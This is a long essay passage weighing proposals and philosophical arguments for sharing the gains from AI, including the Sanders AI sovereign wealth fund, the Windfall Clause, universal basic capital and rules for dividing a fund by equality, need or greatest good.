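Growiec and colleagues used their September 2026 model to compare the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI. They conclude that once AI can do every essential task, the only effective policies for reducing inequality will be those that target the ownership of physical capital, such as computing power and robots, or the income from it. These include universal basic capital and a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

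The result depends on several assumptions. Production needs both machines and thinking, and neither can fully replace the other. AI can replace human thinking completely, and it improves faster than people. Owners of machines, software and labour each earn roughly what their contribution is worth, and people keep saving enough to build more machines. Without new policies, ownership of each kind of asset remains as unequal as it is now. Finally, AI remains aligned with human interests, meaning people stay in control of it. An AI that took over the economy would decide how much people received, and redistribution by governments would no longer matter.

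Under these assumptions, hardware eventually earns almost all the income. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, can reduce inequality at first because ownership of AI software is highly concentrated. Its effect fades as software's share of income shrinks.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the model supports. In their summary table, Growiec and colleagues list taxes on energy, land and consumption as also bringing some reduction in inequality, though a weaker or less certain one. Data centres need land and electricity, so taxes on those fall on part of the income from hardware, and a consumption tax falls on whatever part the owners spend. The model also leaves out how investors respond to each policy, so it would not show if a tax made people build fewer machines and left everyone poorer as well as more equal.

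The model can show how much the size of a stake matters. Suppose nearly all income comes from capital, and a public fund owns a fraction *s* of it and divides the earnings equally. A person whose capital would have earned *k* now receives

*(1 − s)k + sk̄*

where *k̄* is the average. The fund's payment is the same for everyone, so the gap between any two people shrinks to *1 − s* of its former size. If one would have earned $1 million and the other nothing, a 50% stake reduces the gap to $500,000, and a 5% stake reduces it to $950,000. The smaller stake might still save the poorer person from destitution if the economy were rich enough, but it would hardly change the distribution.

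The Sanders bill fits the model better than a deal limited to AI developers, because it also covers chips and data centres. It covers companies that make robots but not those that only use them. If a carmaker replaced its workers with a million robots, the fund would own half of the robot maker and none of the carmaker. In the model, the income from those robots goes mainly to their owners, so as automation spread through the economy, more and more of the gains could go to companies in which the fund has no stake.

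Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their shares of universal basic capital, because inequality would otherwise return. Roemer banned cash sales of his coupons for the same reason. Sanders's fund meets this condition because citizens never hold the stock themselves, while capital accounts meet it only as long as the law prevents their owners from selling.

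### Letting everyone invest

Nick Bostrom, whose common good principle led to the Windfall Clause, has since suggested a model that relies on markets instead of taxes or gifts. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop AGI and sell shares to people around the world, while the governments of the countries where they operate regulate them. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. His model has the advantage of using company law and stock markets that already exist. It also gives foreigners who own part of a leading AI company less reason to fear its success.

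Anthropic's listing in November was a step in this direction, since people outside the United States can now buy its stock through an ordinary broker, whereas Sanders's fund would pay only people in America. But an investor who wanted $1,000 a year at Sanders's 5% payout rate would need $20,000 in shares, about 225 Anthropic shares at the 20 November price. Being allowed to invest is of very little use to the quarter of Americans who have no wealth or owe more than they own.

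Even people with savings would have to pay for the gains that investors already expect. If investors are confident that AI will take over most work, the share price reflects that, and the people who owned the company earlier keep the profit. A worker who pays today's full price gets some protection, which could be valuable, in case AI does even better than investors expect.

A government could buy shares on the open market on behalf of its citizens without permission from the US government or the AI companies. At Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading, a 1% stake would cost about $13 billion. A rich country could easily afford that, but a poor one, whose people might need the income most, would have to borrow the money or take it from schools and hospitals.

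## Why the public might be owed a share

Sanders wants to take half of each AI company without paying, so he needs a theory of what the companies owe the public, which a government buying shares at the market price would not. Matt Bruenig, in an article for the People's Policy Project (2026), finds three reasons in Sanders's case: the companies used everyone's work and should pay for it, voting shares would let the government steer them, and the public would get the income. Influence and income are benefits that a fund might bring, so only the unpaid use of people's work would explain why the companies owe the public anything.

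### The common inheritance

The argument for such a debt has four steps:

1. Companies make AI from knowledge and data that people produced together.
2. This stock of knowledge and data belongs to everyone.
3. Anyone who takes common property for private profit owes the other owners compensation.
4. So the owners of AI owe the public compensation.

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill opens with findings close to these steps but adds a different complaint. One finding describes AI as a public resource that gets its value from humanity's collective intelligence. The next states that a few oligarchs have essentially stolen the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. A company that stole an illustrator's pictures owes the illustrator, whereas one that used a public resource owes everybody, including people who have never drawn or written anything.

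Furendal separates the two complaints by looking at where the data came from. Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist, had posted many fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually good training material. By 2022, users of image generators had noticed that the images often imitated his style. A licence fee could compensate him, much as the software company Adobe has paid people for short videos of themselves walking or opening a door. Such fees might make AI companies less profitable, but they wouldn't require a change in who owns the companies.

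Licensing works badly for the data that people generate by using the internet. One person's data is almost worthless until a company combines it with other people's. Furendal reports that people who sell their data through specialised firms mostly earn $5 to $15 a month, or $60 to $180 a year, far less than the $1,000 that Sanders promises.

It is also doubtful that people agreed to this use. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers had answered one another's questions since 2008, banned answers written by AI and then sold AI developers access to its whole collection. When users complained, it pointed to terms of service under which it owned what they had written. But many of them had accepted those terms years before anyone thought of training a language model on their answers.

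Furendal therefore prefers to treat data as a "digital commons", part of the wider culture that each generation inherits. On this view, a person has a right to compensation as a co-owner of the commons, whether or not they contributed to it.

He takes the duty to compensate from two earlier writers. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that the earth originally belonged to everyone, so people who turned land into private property owed something to those they shut out. He wanted everyone to receive a sum of money at the age of 21. Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher and prominent advocate of basic income, extends the idea to technology and well-paid jobs. He regards the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for using what everyone has inherited.

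### What the companies took

Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies relied on other people's work. Sanders quotes Altman himself as saying that the models learned from our "collective experience". The law professor Ilya Somin objects in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that almost everything relies on other people's work. Refrigerators depend on earlier science, and his own writing on democracy draws on ideas from ancient Greece. If such reliance justifies taking half of an AI company, he argues, it could justify taking almost any property.

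Van Parijs could accept most of this, because he thinks producers in general owe the fee. But his argument supports a broad tax, and Sanders needs a reason to single out AI. The best reason is probably that AI companies sell people's inherited knowledge back to them in products that can do their jobs, whereas a refrigerator maker uses physics without putting physicists out of work.

The claim that the inheritance belongs to everyone seems to me the weakest step, or at least the one that its supporters defend least.

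People can produce something together without owning it together. Scientific results and old books are in the public domain, so anyone, including a company, may use them for free. Sanders compares this knowledge with oil, but Norway could charge for its oil because the state legally owned the deposits under the seabed, and no state owns human knowledge. If humanity owns it, the Americans who would receive Sanders's payments hold only about 4% of the claim. Jacobin reports a similar objection from Cecilia Rikap.

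Furendal himself raises another problem. When Paine's landowner fences a field, nobody else can farm it, but a company that copies a website doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. AI companies add labour by cleaning and labelling the data and paying people to correct the models' answers. A sceptic could therefore compare data to a stream on which a company builds a hydroelectric plant. The company owns the electricity, and the water is still there for anyone who wants to build another plant.

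Locke's theory has its own difficulties. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who built on it, asked why someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea should gain the sea instead of losing the juice. Users add labour too, not only companies. The Cato Institute's *Locke, Meet Claude* applies the theory to them, arguing that an AI tool becomes more like their own property as they tailor it to their goals and values. It also quotes Locke's condition that there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others".

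Furendal in effect answers the sceptic that AI companies have not met this condition, because nobody will be able to extract the value of the commons so easily again. He argues that the companies have already used most of the good human text, and that training on the output of other models may cause "model collapse", in which errors build up from one model to the next. He adds that AI-written pages are filling the web and undermining the news sites that pay people to write well.

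His 2024 warning about model collapse has not held up well. Collapse occurs in experiments where each model learns mainly from the output of the one before. When researchers keep the human text and add machine-made text to it, the errors stay limited. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned much of its reasoning by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check. Models have kept improving quickly since then. A company that trains on all the good text also does not use it up, and Furendal accepts that the human writing from before about 2022 will always be there.

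His point about access has held up better. Many website owners now block the programs that collect training data, or charge for data they used to give away. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked these programs by default on new customers' sites. Newcomers can therefore collect less data for free than the first companies could. But this most directly harms would-be competitors, and a government could help them by opening up the data without paying the public anything.

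The public may have lost something other than data. In *Intellectual Property Won't Stop AI*, Snow tells fellow writers that AI developers are taking something "more diffuse and more profound" than their individual works. The Jacobin article against nationalising AI describes an economic loss of this kind, in which workers lose the bargaining power their knowledge gave them once employers can get that knowledge more cheaply elsewhere. Rutkowski still has every picture he made, but a customer who gets a similar picture from a machine won't pay him for one.

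A human student who learned Rutkowski's style and undercut him would owe him nothing, so taking an artist's customers does not by itself create a debt. But a student can take only a few commissions, while a model can replace all of them and do the same in many other trades at once. Someone who thinks this difference in scale matters morally can accept that the data is still available to everyone and still believe that the companies owe the public something.

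### What the builders added

Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, thinks Sanders has confused the raw material with the product. In Truth on the Market's *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, he argues that data becomes valuable only through discovery and technical judgment, as people try new ways to combine resources without knowing whether anyone will buy the result. The Volokh Conspiracy article adds that customers and competition should decide what this contribution is worth. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, by contrast, write that the models would be worthless without the public's data.

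Both sides can be right, so we can't use either argument to decide how to divide the money. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion but would be worth nothing if either the data or the builders were missing. If we measure each side's contribution by the value that would be lost without it, each contributed $100 billion, and together they contributed twice what the model is worth.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids counting the money twice. It averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could join. Here, whoever joins second adds the whole $100 billion, so each side gets $50 billion. That matches Sanders's 50% only because the example has two parties. If investors, engineers and chipmakers count as separate parties, and the model requires every party's contribution, the public's share falls to a quarter.

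Paine's own rule is more practical. He thought landowners should keep the value of their improvements and pay the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. Under this rule, the power company would own its electricity and pay for using the stream.

Setting a ground-rent for data is hard because the price depends on who can refuse to sell. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts. Google could have managed without them, which kept the price down. A single body that could withhold everything humanity has written might demand nearly all the profit from AI. A fair rent presumably lies between these extremes, but the common-inheritance argument doesn't determine where.

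### Compensation or ownership

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the companies should pay. Furendal thinks a basic income or a grant to every citizen might be enough. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* proposes such a scheme, which would give the public an income from AI without any ownership of it. Large technology companies would pay a fee when their models produced output, and the money would go to Americans through a fund. In return, the companies would get a licence to train on public data. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing.

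Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue directly from the use of people's data to co-ownership, but the argument needs another step. A builder who used stolen bricks would owe the owner the price of the bricks, and perhaps damages, but not half the house.

Somin wants creators to sue for those damages, because a federal fund would give any illegal profits to the government and nothing to the people whose work the companies had misused. Some creators have already won money this way. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. That is roughly 0.1% of the $1.3 trillion the company was worth when its shares began trading in November 2026. The judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful in itself, so the lawsuit does little for anyone with a more general claim.

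Furendal considers public ownership anyway because AI may undermine the welfare state just as more people come to need it. Neither unemployed workers nor the machines that replace them pay income tax. Governments could tax capital or land instead, but many people feel such taxes take what is rightfully someone else's. If a public fund owned part of the AI companies, citizens would collect dividends as legitimate owners. Furendal thinks a fund is also easier to explain than a land tax, since land values have nothing to do with why people lost their jobs.

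This advantage depends on how the fund gets its shares. If it buys them, it can truthfully tell people that they are ordinary shareholders, but if it takes them by law, it will face the same resentment when the shares are transferred. Somin already calls the Sanders plan expropriation. Furendal's stronger case for ownership rests on democracy and concentrated power, so it would hold even if the companies had paid for all their data.

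### Exploitation without workers

Socialists demanded common ownership long before AI models were trained on scraped text, and their older argument starts from labour. Marxists say employers exploit workers when they keep what the workers' surplus labour produces. Workers accept this because they own no machines and would otherwise have nothing to live on.

Suppose automation is complete in the invented economy of 100 people. The ten owners of the machines now receive all 100 units of output, and the other ninety people receive nothing. Since nobody works, nobody does surplus labour, so the owners exploit no one in Marx's sense. The ninety are worse off than any exploited worker, but the traditional complaint about exploitation no longer applies to them.

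A socialist could reply that earlier workers built the machines. This is a good answer for the first robots and for today's AI, since AI companies still depend on many people to label data and correct answers. It becomes less convincing after robots have built several generations of other robots. It also bases the claim to a share on having done the work, so only particular workers and perhaps their heirs would qualify, which leaves out much of the public.

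Before he proposed coupon socialism, John Roemer redefined exploitation so that people could be exploited without working. Under his definition, a group is exploited by everyone else if leaving the economy with an equal share per person of its productive assets would make the group better off and the others worse off. The ninety would leave with 90% of the machines and produce one unit each, while each owner's income would fall from ten units to one. By Roemer's definition, the owners exploit the ninety, who have never worked for them. But the definition assumes that everyone has an equal claim to the machines, which the owners would deny.

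The socialist argument from dependence holds up much better under full automation. As long as firms need workers, owners and workers depend on each other. Once machines do all the work, the owners no longer need workers, but people who own no machines still need the owners for food. Even if the owners are generous, everyone else depends on their goodwill.

This argument for ownership is better than the one from data, because a basic income lasts only as long as the government can keep taxing the owners. It doesn't require equal ownership, though. People who securely owned enough machinery to live on would not depend on the rich for survival, however much more the rich owned. The argument also applies to farms, power stations and robot factories as much as to AI companies, so a public stake in AI alone would only partly address it.

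### Shared risk

Longtermists rely much less on what the companies took, and one of their arguments is based on the risk from AI. If very powerful AI went wrong, it might kill people everywhere, including people who had never used it or agreed to its development. Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn have argued that everyone exposed to this risk should get some of the benefit as compensation. Dafoe and Flynn are also among O'Keefe's co-authors on the Windfall Clause.

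This would give people a claim against the companies, possibly an enormous one. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that standard, a company that exposed someone to a 1% risk of death would owe that person $130,000. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American, enough to compensate for a risk of about 0.16%. For a 1% risk, the companies would owe Americans alone about $44 trillion, three times the Sanders office's estimate of the companies' worth.

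Sums like these suggest that money is the wrong remedy for a large risk. Nobody may play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, even if they compensate the stranger. If the companies are imposing a 1% risk of death on everyone, people's first claim is for the companies to stop or make the technology safer. Compensation makes more sense for whatever small risk remains after the companies have taken every reasonable precaution. Even then, the Windfall Clause would be an odd way to pay it, because a company that endangered everyone without making huge profits would owe little or nothing.

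Guastella makes a financial version of the argument in Jacobin. He reports that AI stocks make up 45% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and fears that a crash could bring down the whole economy. If taxpayers then have to rescue the industry, he thinks the public should own it. This argument doesn't depend on a special theory of property, since private investors who rescue a company usually demand shares too. But it would justify public ownership only after a rescue.

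### Need and blame

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that existing policies are unlikely to spread the gains from AI in the way that does the most good. Economists often assume that each doubling of income improves someone's life by about the same amount. On that assumption, an extra $1,000 does about 70 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $100,000.

This is a strong reason to give money to poor people, but it applies just as well to a fortune from oil or perfume as to one from AI. It also doesn't give the public as a whole a claim, since people with comfortable incomes could not complain if everything went to the poor. It might even favour leaving the money with a billionaire who would give it all to the most effective charities over putting it in a fund that paid every American the same amount.

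The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?* also judges the Sanders plan by its consequences. It lists as one point in the plan's favour that public ownership might make companies give more weight to the risks of AI. This argument could justify a fund even if the companies had never owed the public anything.

The argument from unemployment comes closer to showing that people have a right to a share. If AI can outperform people at every task, those without jobs will not be lazy or unwilling to learn. By the time they have retrained, their new skills may be obsolete too. O'Keefe and colleagues add that poorer countries could lose the chance to develop through industries that depend on cheap labour. They also note that people across the political spectrum are more willing to support those who cannot work through no fault of their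 own.

But unemployed people being blameless doesn't put the AI companies at fault. People who lose their homes in an earthquake are blameless too, and they have a claim on their fellow citizens, who help them through taxes. On this reasoning, AI companies should pay because they can afford to, along with everyone else who can. The case for a voluntary global fund is stronger for someone like a garment worker in a poor country who loses her job to an American company's AI, because her own government may have no way to tax that company.

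O'Keefe and colleagues write about compensating the unemployed, which sounds like paying a debt. But the Windfall Clause takes the form of a donation, and nobody can demand that a company sign it. Furendal expects the clause to remain an empty promise. Someone who believes the companies already owe the money will also find it strange to wait for them to offer it.

### What believers in property might accept

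In Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, the socialist writer Ben Burgis argues that if technology executives are right about how many livelihoods their products will destroy, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. As his title suggests, he thinks this should also persuade people who aren't socialists.

Someone who believes in strong property rights can answer that a company takes nothing that belongs to workers when it makes their jobs unnecessary, because workers don't own their jobs. Similarly, a bakery that wins all of its neighbour's customers owes the neighbour nothing, because the neighbour never owned the customers.

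Yet even Nozick, who thought most redistributive taxation was unjust, kept a version of Locke's condition that people may not acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if nobody had acquired it. On his view, someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, but a medical researcher who invents a drug from easily available materials may set any price, because the drug would not exist without the researcher.

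An AI model looks more like the drug, since it would not exist if nobody had built it. But a new drug doesn't take away patients' other ways of staying alive, whereas AI might take away most people's only way of earning a living. A follower of Nozick who found that difference decisive would have to accept that the companies owed something. They would owe enough to keep people no worse off than they would have been without the companies' AI, which might be a modest income and no shares.

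## Who receives a share, and by what rule

Anyone sharing the gains from AI can give everyone an equal sum, give more to people in greater need, or spend each dollar wherever it does the most good, even if most people receive none of the money. Roemer's coupons and the Windfall Trust both use equal shares, so that rule has both socialist and longtermist supporters. Giving by need is mainly a socialist rule, while the people who favor doing the most good are mainly longtermists.

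### Marx's two phases

Marx gave the need rule its best-known wording in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*. He wrote it in 1875 against the draft programme of a German workers' party that was about to hold its founding congress in Gotha. The draft promised all members of society an equal right to the "undiminished" proceeds of labour.

Marx replied that no society could hand out everything it produced. It first has to replace worn-out equipment, expand production, and keep a reserve against accidents and natural disasters. It then has to pay for administration, schools, health services, and support for people who cannot work. It can divide only the remainder among individuals.

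In Marx's first phase after capitalism, workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked, minus a deduction for the common funds. Someone who worked 40 hours and gave up 10 could collect goods that had taken 30 hours to make. He thought this was an advance on capitalism but still unfair. A stronger worker could earn more, and a worker with three children would have to feed four people with the same number of certificates as a worker with no children. In a later phase, once wealth was abundant and people worked because they wanted to, society could adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!"

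The first-phase rule fails under full automation, because nobody would work and so nobody would earn a certificate. Everyone would have to live on the fund for people unable to work, which Marx treats as one deduction among several. An automated society that wanted to follow him would have to skip the first phase and distribute according to need.

Marx says in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that it is a mistake to put the main stress on distribution, since who gets what follows from who owns the means of production. That is largely true when ten people own all the machines, but a public that owned them all would still have to decide how much went to an unemployed translator and how much to a sick child.

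### One sum divided three ways

Suppose a fund has $100 billion to spend once, in a world of 8.2 billion people. In a rich country, ten million people have lost their jobs to AI. Each receives $15,000 a year in benefits and needs $35,000 to live modestly there. Abroad, 800 million people, about as many as the World Bank counts as extremely poor, each live on $700 a year and need $1,100. The possible recipients also include people not yet born.

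| Rule | Displaced workers | The very poor abroad | Everyone else alive | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $12 each | $12 each | $12 each | Nothing, unless the fund saves some |
| Need, with the same fraction of each person's shortfall | $3,846 each | $77 each | Nothing | Nothing |
| Most good, if the fund only gives cash to people alive now | Nothing | $125 each | Nothing | Nothing |

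Equal shares send about 90% of the money to people in neither group, including every billionaire.

If the fund is divided by need, who gets how much depends on what counts as a need. The shortfalls add up to $520 billion, so the fund can cover 19% of each. A displaced worker gets 50 times as much as a poor person abroad because rent and food cost much more in a rich country. If need meant hunger or untreated illness anywhere, most of the money would go abroad.

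The bottom row assumes, as before, that each doubling of income improves a life by about the same amount. An extra dollar then does about 21 times as much good for someone on $700 as for someone on $15,000, and the displaced workers get nothing. This is a problem for the Windfall Clause, since job loss is one of the main reasons for having it. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for the narrower aim of reducing the harm that AI itself does. A fund with that aim would pay the workers but do less good per dollar.

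### The case against only paying cash

O'Keefe and colleagues think a basic income could do a great deal of good, but they want a windfall to fund other things too. They cite findings from before 2020 by the charity evaluator GiveWell that cash was very effective against poverty, but that preventing malaria and treating children for worms did more good per dollar. In 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate for cash three- to fourfold, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

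Their other main objection is that people who receive cash will spend too little of it on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Suppose a vaccine would cost $10 billion to develop and be worth $5 to every person alive, or $41 billion in total. Nobody who receives $12 has much reason to put any of it towards the vaccine, because one contribution makes no difference and they would benefit anyway. A fund that kept back a tenth of the money could pay for it.

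They add that a universal payment is badly aimed at the people whom AI harms, as the $12 in the table suggests.

An egalitarian can answer that the gains belong to the people, who are entitled to their shares whether or not they will use them well. A company doesn't withhold a shareholder's dividend because a malaria charity would spend it better. Someone also has to judge which uses are better, and in the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund that would be its expert managers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people disagree deeply about what is good, and suggest that the public might elect some of the people who make these decisions.

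The case for equal shares depends on why the public has a claim at all. If humanity owns the data that AI companies used, equal shares follow fairly naturally. If the claim rests on poverty or lost work, it is hard to see why a surgeon in Zurich should receive as much as a farmer in Malawi. Common ownership also doesn't rule out joint spending. Marx insisted on paying for schools and health services before dividing anything among individuals, and he expected spending on these services to grow.

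O'Keefe and colleagues are also interested in a method called "Liberal Radicalism", which would let the public choose which public goods to fund. People give their own money to projects, and a central fund tops up each project until its total is

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

where each *c* is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project receives only that $100. Projects with many supporters therefore get far more help than those with one rich supporter. The weakness is that a rich supporter who can pass as 100 people, or pay 100 people to contribute, gets the larger sum too.

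### People not yet born

Longtermism has made no difference to the results so far, because all the recipients are alive today. If future people count equally, a fund might save some of the money for them or spend it on preventing a catastrophe.

The $100 billion cannot be divided equally among everyone who will ever live, because nobody knows how many people that will be. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) mention in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the reachable universe might support something like 10³⁵ human lives. A fund could instead invest the money and spend only the return. At 4% a year after inflation, it would have $4 billion to spend each year, or about 49 cents per person at today's population, for as long as the fund lasted.

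The argument for saving is less obvious under the other two rules, because later generations will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich, and a dollar will do about a seventh as much good. But a dollar invested at 4% will have become about $50, so in theory saving still does about seven times as much good as spending now. That requires that nobody raid the fund or rewrite its rules for a century, and OpenAI's profit cap lasted only six years.

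Preventing catastrophes is where longtermism can change the answer completely. If spending *C* dollars lowers the chance of human extinction by *p*, and *N* people would otherwise lose their lives or never live at all, the cost of each life saved, on average, is

*C / (p × N)*

Suppose $100 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, that costs about $122,000 per life saved. Mosquito nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so the first money should go to nets. But malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year, and the cheap opportunities would soon run out. Safety becomes the better use once *N*, the number of present and future people counted, passes 200 billion, which takes about 1,500 years of births at today's rate. However, the one in 10,000 figure is invented, and nobody can measure the real one. If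 it were one in a million, *N* would have to include about 150,000 years of births.

The calculation also assumes that it is a loss if people never come to exist. Someone can believe that future people matter as much as we do and still reject this assumption, since a person who never exists misses nothing. Someone with this view would have less reason to spend money on preventing extinction, but as much reason as anyone to prevent a permanent dictatorship, because people would be living under it.

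O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would consider future generations. The Windfall Trust could invest for people born later, but neither institution gives priority to reducing catastrophic risk.

Socialist concern for later generations goes back to Marx. In the third volume of *Capital*, he writes that even all existing societies together do not own the earth, but only have the use of it and must hand it on in a better condition. His deductions for equipment and reserves would help meet that duty, though in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* he calls them an economic necessity, not a matter of fairness. Roemer's coupons return to the state at death so that the next generation can start equal. Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026) warns that countries whose banks, courts and hospitals run on foreign-owned AI will leave their descendants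 as "permanent digital tenants".

A duty to hand things on in good condition doesn't depend on how many people will live, so it avoids the enormous numbers in longtermist calculations. It also gives less guidance on choosing between a malaria programme and AI safety, because it doesn't provide a way to value either one.

### If there is plenty for everyone

These choices are hard because $100 billion divided among 8.2 billion people is only about $12 each. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could make sharing so cheap that even slight generosity would be enough.

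Bostrom and colleagues imagine giving everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of the world's output. For the 7.6 billion people alive when they wrote, that would take an economy of about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times the size of the world economy in 2017, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries. Reaching that size takes about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the economy to double every year or even every month once machines can match the human brain.

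If world output grew a thousandfold from today's $110 trillion, giving $40,000 to each of 8.2 billion people would cost only 0.3% of it, and the owners of AI could keep the other 99.7%. Bostrom and his co-authors think that in such a world it matters much less whether the rich give 1% or 10% than whether they give anything at all. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

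Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks abundance would also give the powerful a selfish reason to share. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) assumes that each doubling of someone's resources is worth about the same to them. If two countries each own half of everything and share the gains equally while the economy grows by a factor *G*, each ends up with *G* times what it had. If one seizes everything, it ends up with *2G* times what it had, only one more doubling than it would get by sharing.

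Drexler doesn't put odds on a successful grab, but they are easy to work out for this case. Suppose a country that tries and fails is left with what it had at the start. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

*log G / log 2G*

If the economy grows by 50%, a country needs more than a 37% chance of success for grabbing the gains to be better than sharing them. If the economy grows a thousandfold, it needs more than a 91% chance, because a country that would become a thousand times richer by sharing has much more to lose. The case for sharing would be even stronger if a failed grab led to war.

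The outcome Drexler describes is very unequal. Billionaires would "remain on top" and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft.

An obvious objection is that some things stay scarce. If everyone's income rises a thousandfold, so does the price of a house on a particular beach, and the richest bidder still gets it. Power is similar, since two groups spending money to influence an election each gain influence only by how much they spend compared with the other. Drexler's calculation treats owning everything as one doubling better than owning half, but a group that owns everything can rule alone, while a group that owns half has to negotiate.

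Socialists think this problem already exists. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) doubts that even a large public stake in AI would work as intended while the ultrarich have so much political influence. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) calls the concentration of power, wealth and control the most urgent risk from AI.

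The longtermists largely agree about power. Drexler concedes that people tend to use great resources at others' expense, and hopes that new defensive technology could prevent this. Bostrom and his co-authors also want power to remain widely spread, because most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. Their abundance argument supports a generous minimum for everyone, but it doesn't justify being unconcerned about who has the other 99.7%.

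It also shows only that sharing would be cheap, not that it would happen. In the example above, bringing 800 million people up to $1,100 a year would cost $320 billion, already only about 0.3% of world output. The world could have afforded this for years and has not done it. Governments do give some aid. The main donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in 2024, and an extremely rich country that kept to that rate might do enough. But the United States, where the largest AI companies are, gave 0.22% that year and closed its main aid agency the following year.

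### One country or the whole world

O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default because AI's effects will be worldwide. The argument from shared risk also applies worldwide. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who bears some of the risk from AI even though she has never heard of it.

A worldwide distribution could still follow different rules. If the $100 billion were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would get about $518 million, or roughly $52,000 for each inhabitant of Tuvalu and 36 cents for each inhabitant of India. Equal shares per person would avoid this disparity, but poor countries might still have a case for getting more, or for getting it sooner. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider guaranteeing every country some projects, because people in rich countries might object to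 a fund that never spent anything on them.

Sanders's office hopes to pay each American about $1,029 a year. Divided among everyone in the world, the same money would come to $43 each. That is a small sum for most Americans, but it would raise the income of someone living on $700 a year by 6%.

Cecilia Rikap, whose book *The Rulers* is about the power of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, calls the American plan a "nationalist trap" because people everywhere supplied the data. Jacobin reports that she wants new public institutions under "international, democratic control". In *Nationalization*, published by the Communist Party USA, Case (2026) also rejects nationalisation and asks for a Marxist analysis instead of a nationalist one.

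Marx offers some support for sharing the gains across national borders. He complained that the draft Gotha Programme approached the workers' movement from the "narrowest national standpoint" and reduced internationalism to a phrase about the brotherhood of peoples. But he also thought it self-evident that workers had to organise in their own country first.

The practical argument for a national fund is that Congress can make companies pay and no world body can, though such a fund would leave out 96% of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary contract partly because they did not expect a legally enforceable tax with worldwide payments to be politically feasible. O'Keefe explained in a talk about the project that governments mostly spend taxes on their own voters, whereas Bostrom's common good principle requires a more even spread. No AI company has yet announced signing such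 a contract.

Sanders could meet part of Rikap's objection by sending a tenth of the payments abroad. Each American would give up about $103 a year, and the 800 million poorest people would get about $44 each. This would be easier to write into the law at the start than to add later, once 340 million people were used to receiving the full amount.

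## Who controls AI once its income is shared

Imagine two AI companies, one controlled by its founders and the other by an elected council. Their models are equally good, and each company will pay every citizen $1,000 a year forever. Is anything wrong with the founders' company?

If citizens care about more than income, it matters who controls the company. Founders who share its income still decide whether the police may use the model to search people's messages, which armies may buy it, and when a new version is safe enough to release. A citizen who dislikes one of these decisions can only complain. If elected councillors controlled the company, the citizen could also help to vote them out.

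The founders might well make better decisions than a council elected by voters. The council could sell to the police to raise the dividend, while founders who understood the risks might refuse. The objection to the founders' company therefore has to rest on more than the quality of its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit would object that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave.

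This doesn't count against every business. A baker who decides alone which bread to sell makes nobody less free, because there is another bakery down the road. The founders' company is a problem to the extent that people cannot avoid it. A job applicant can refuse to use a chatbot, but can't choose which model an employer uses to sort the applications. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, similarly contrasts choosing among options on a screen with influencing what those options are. She cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

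### Benefit without control

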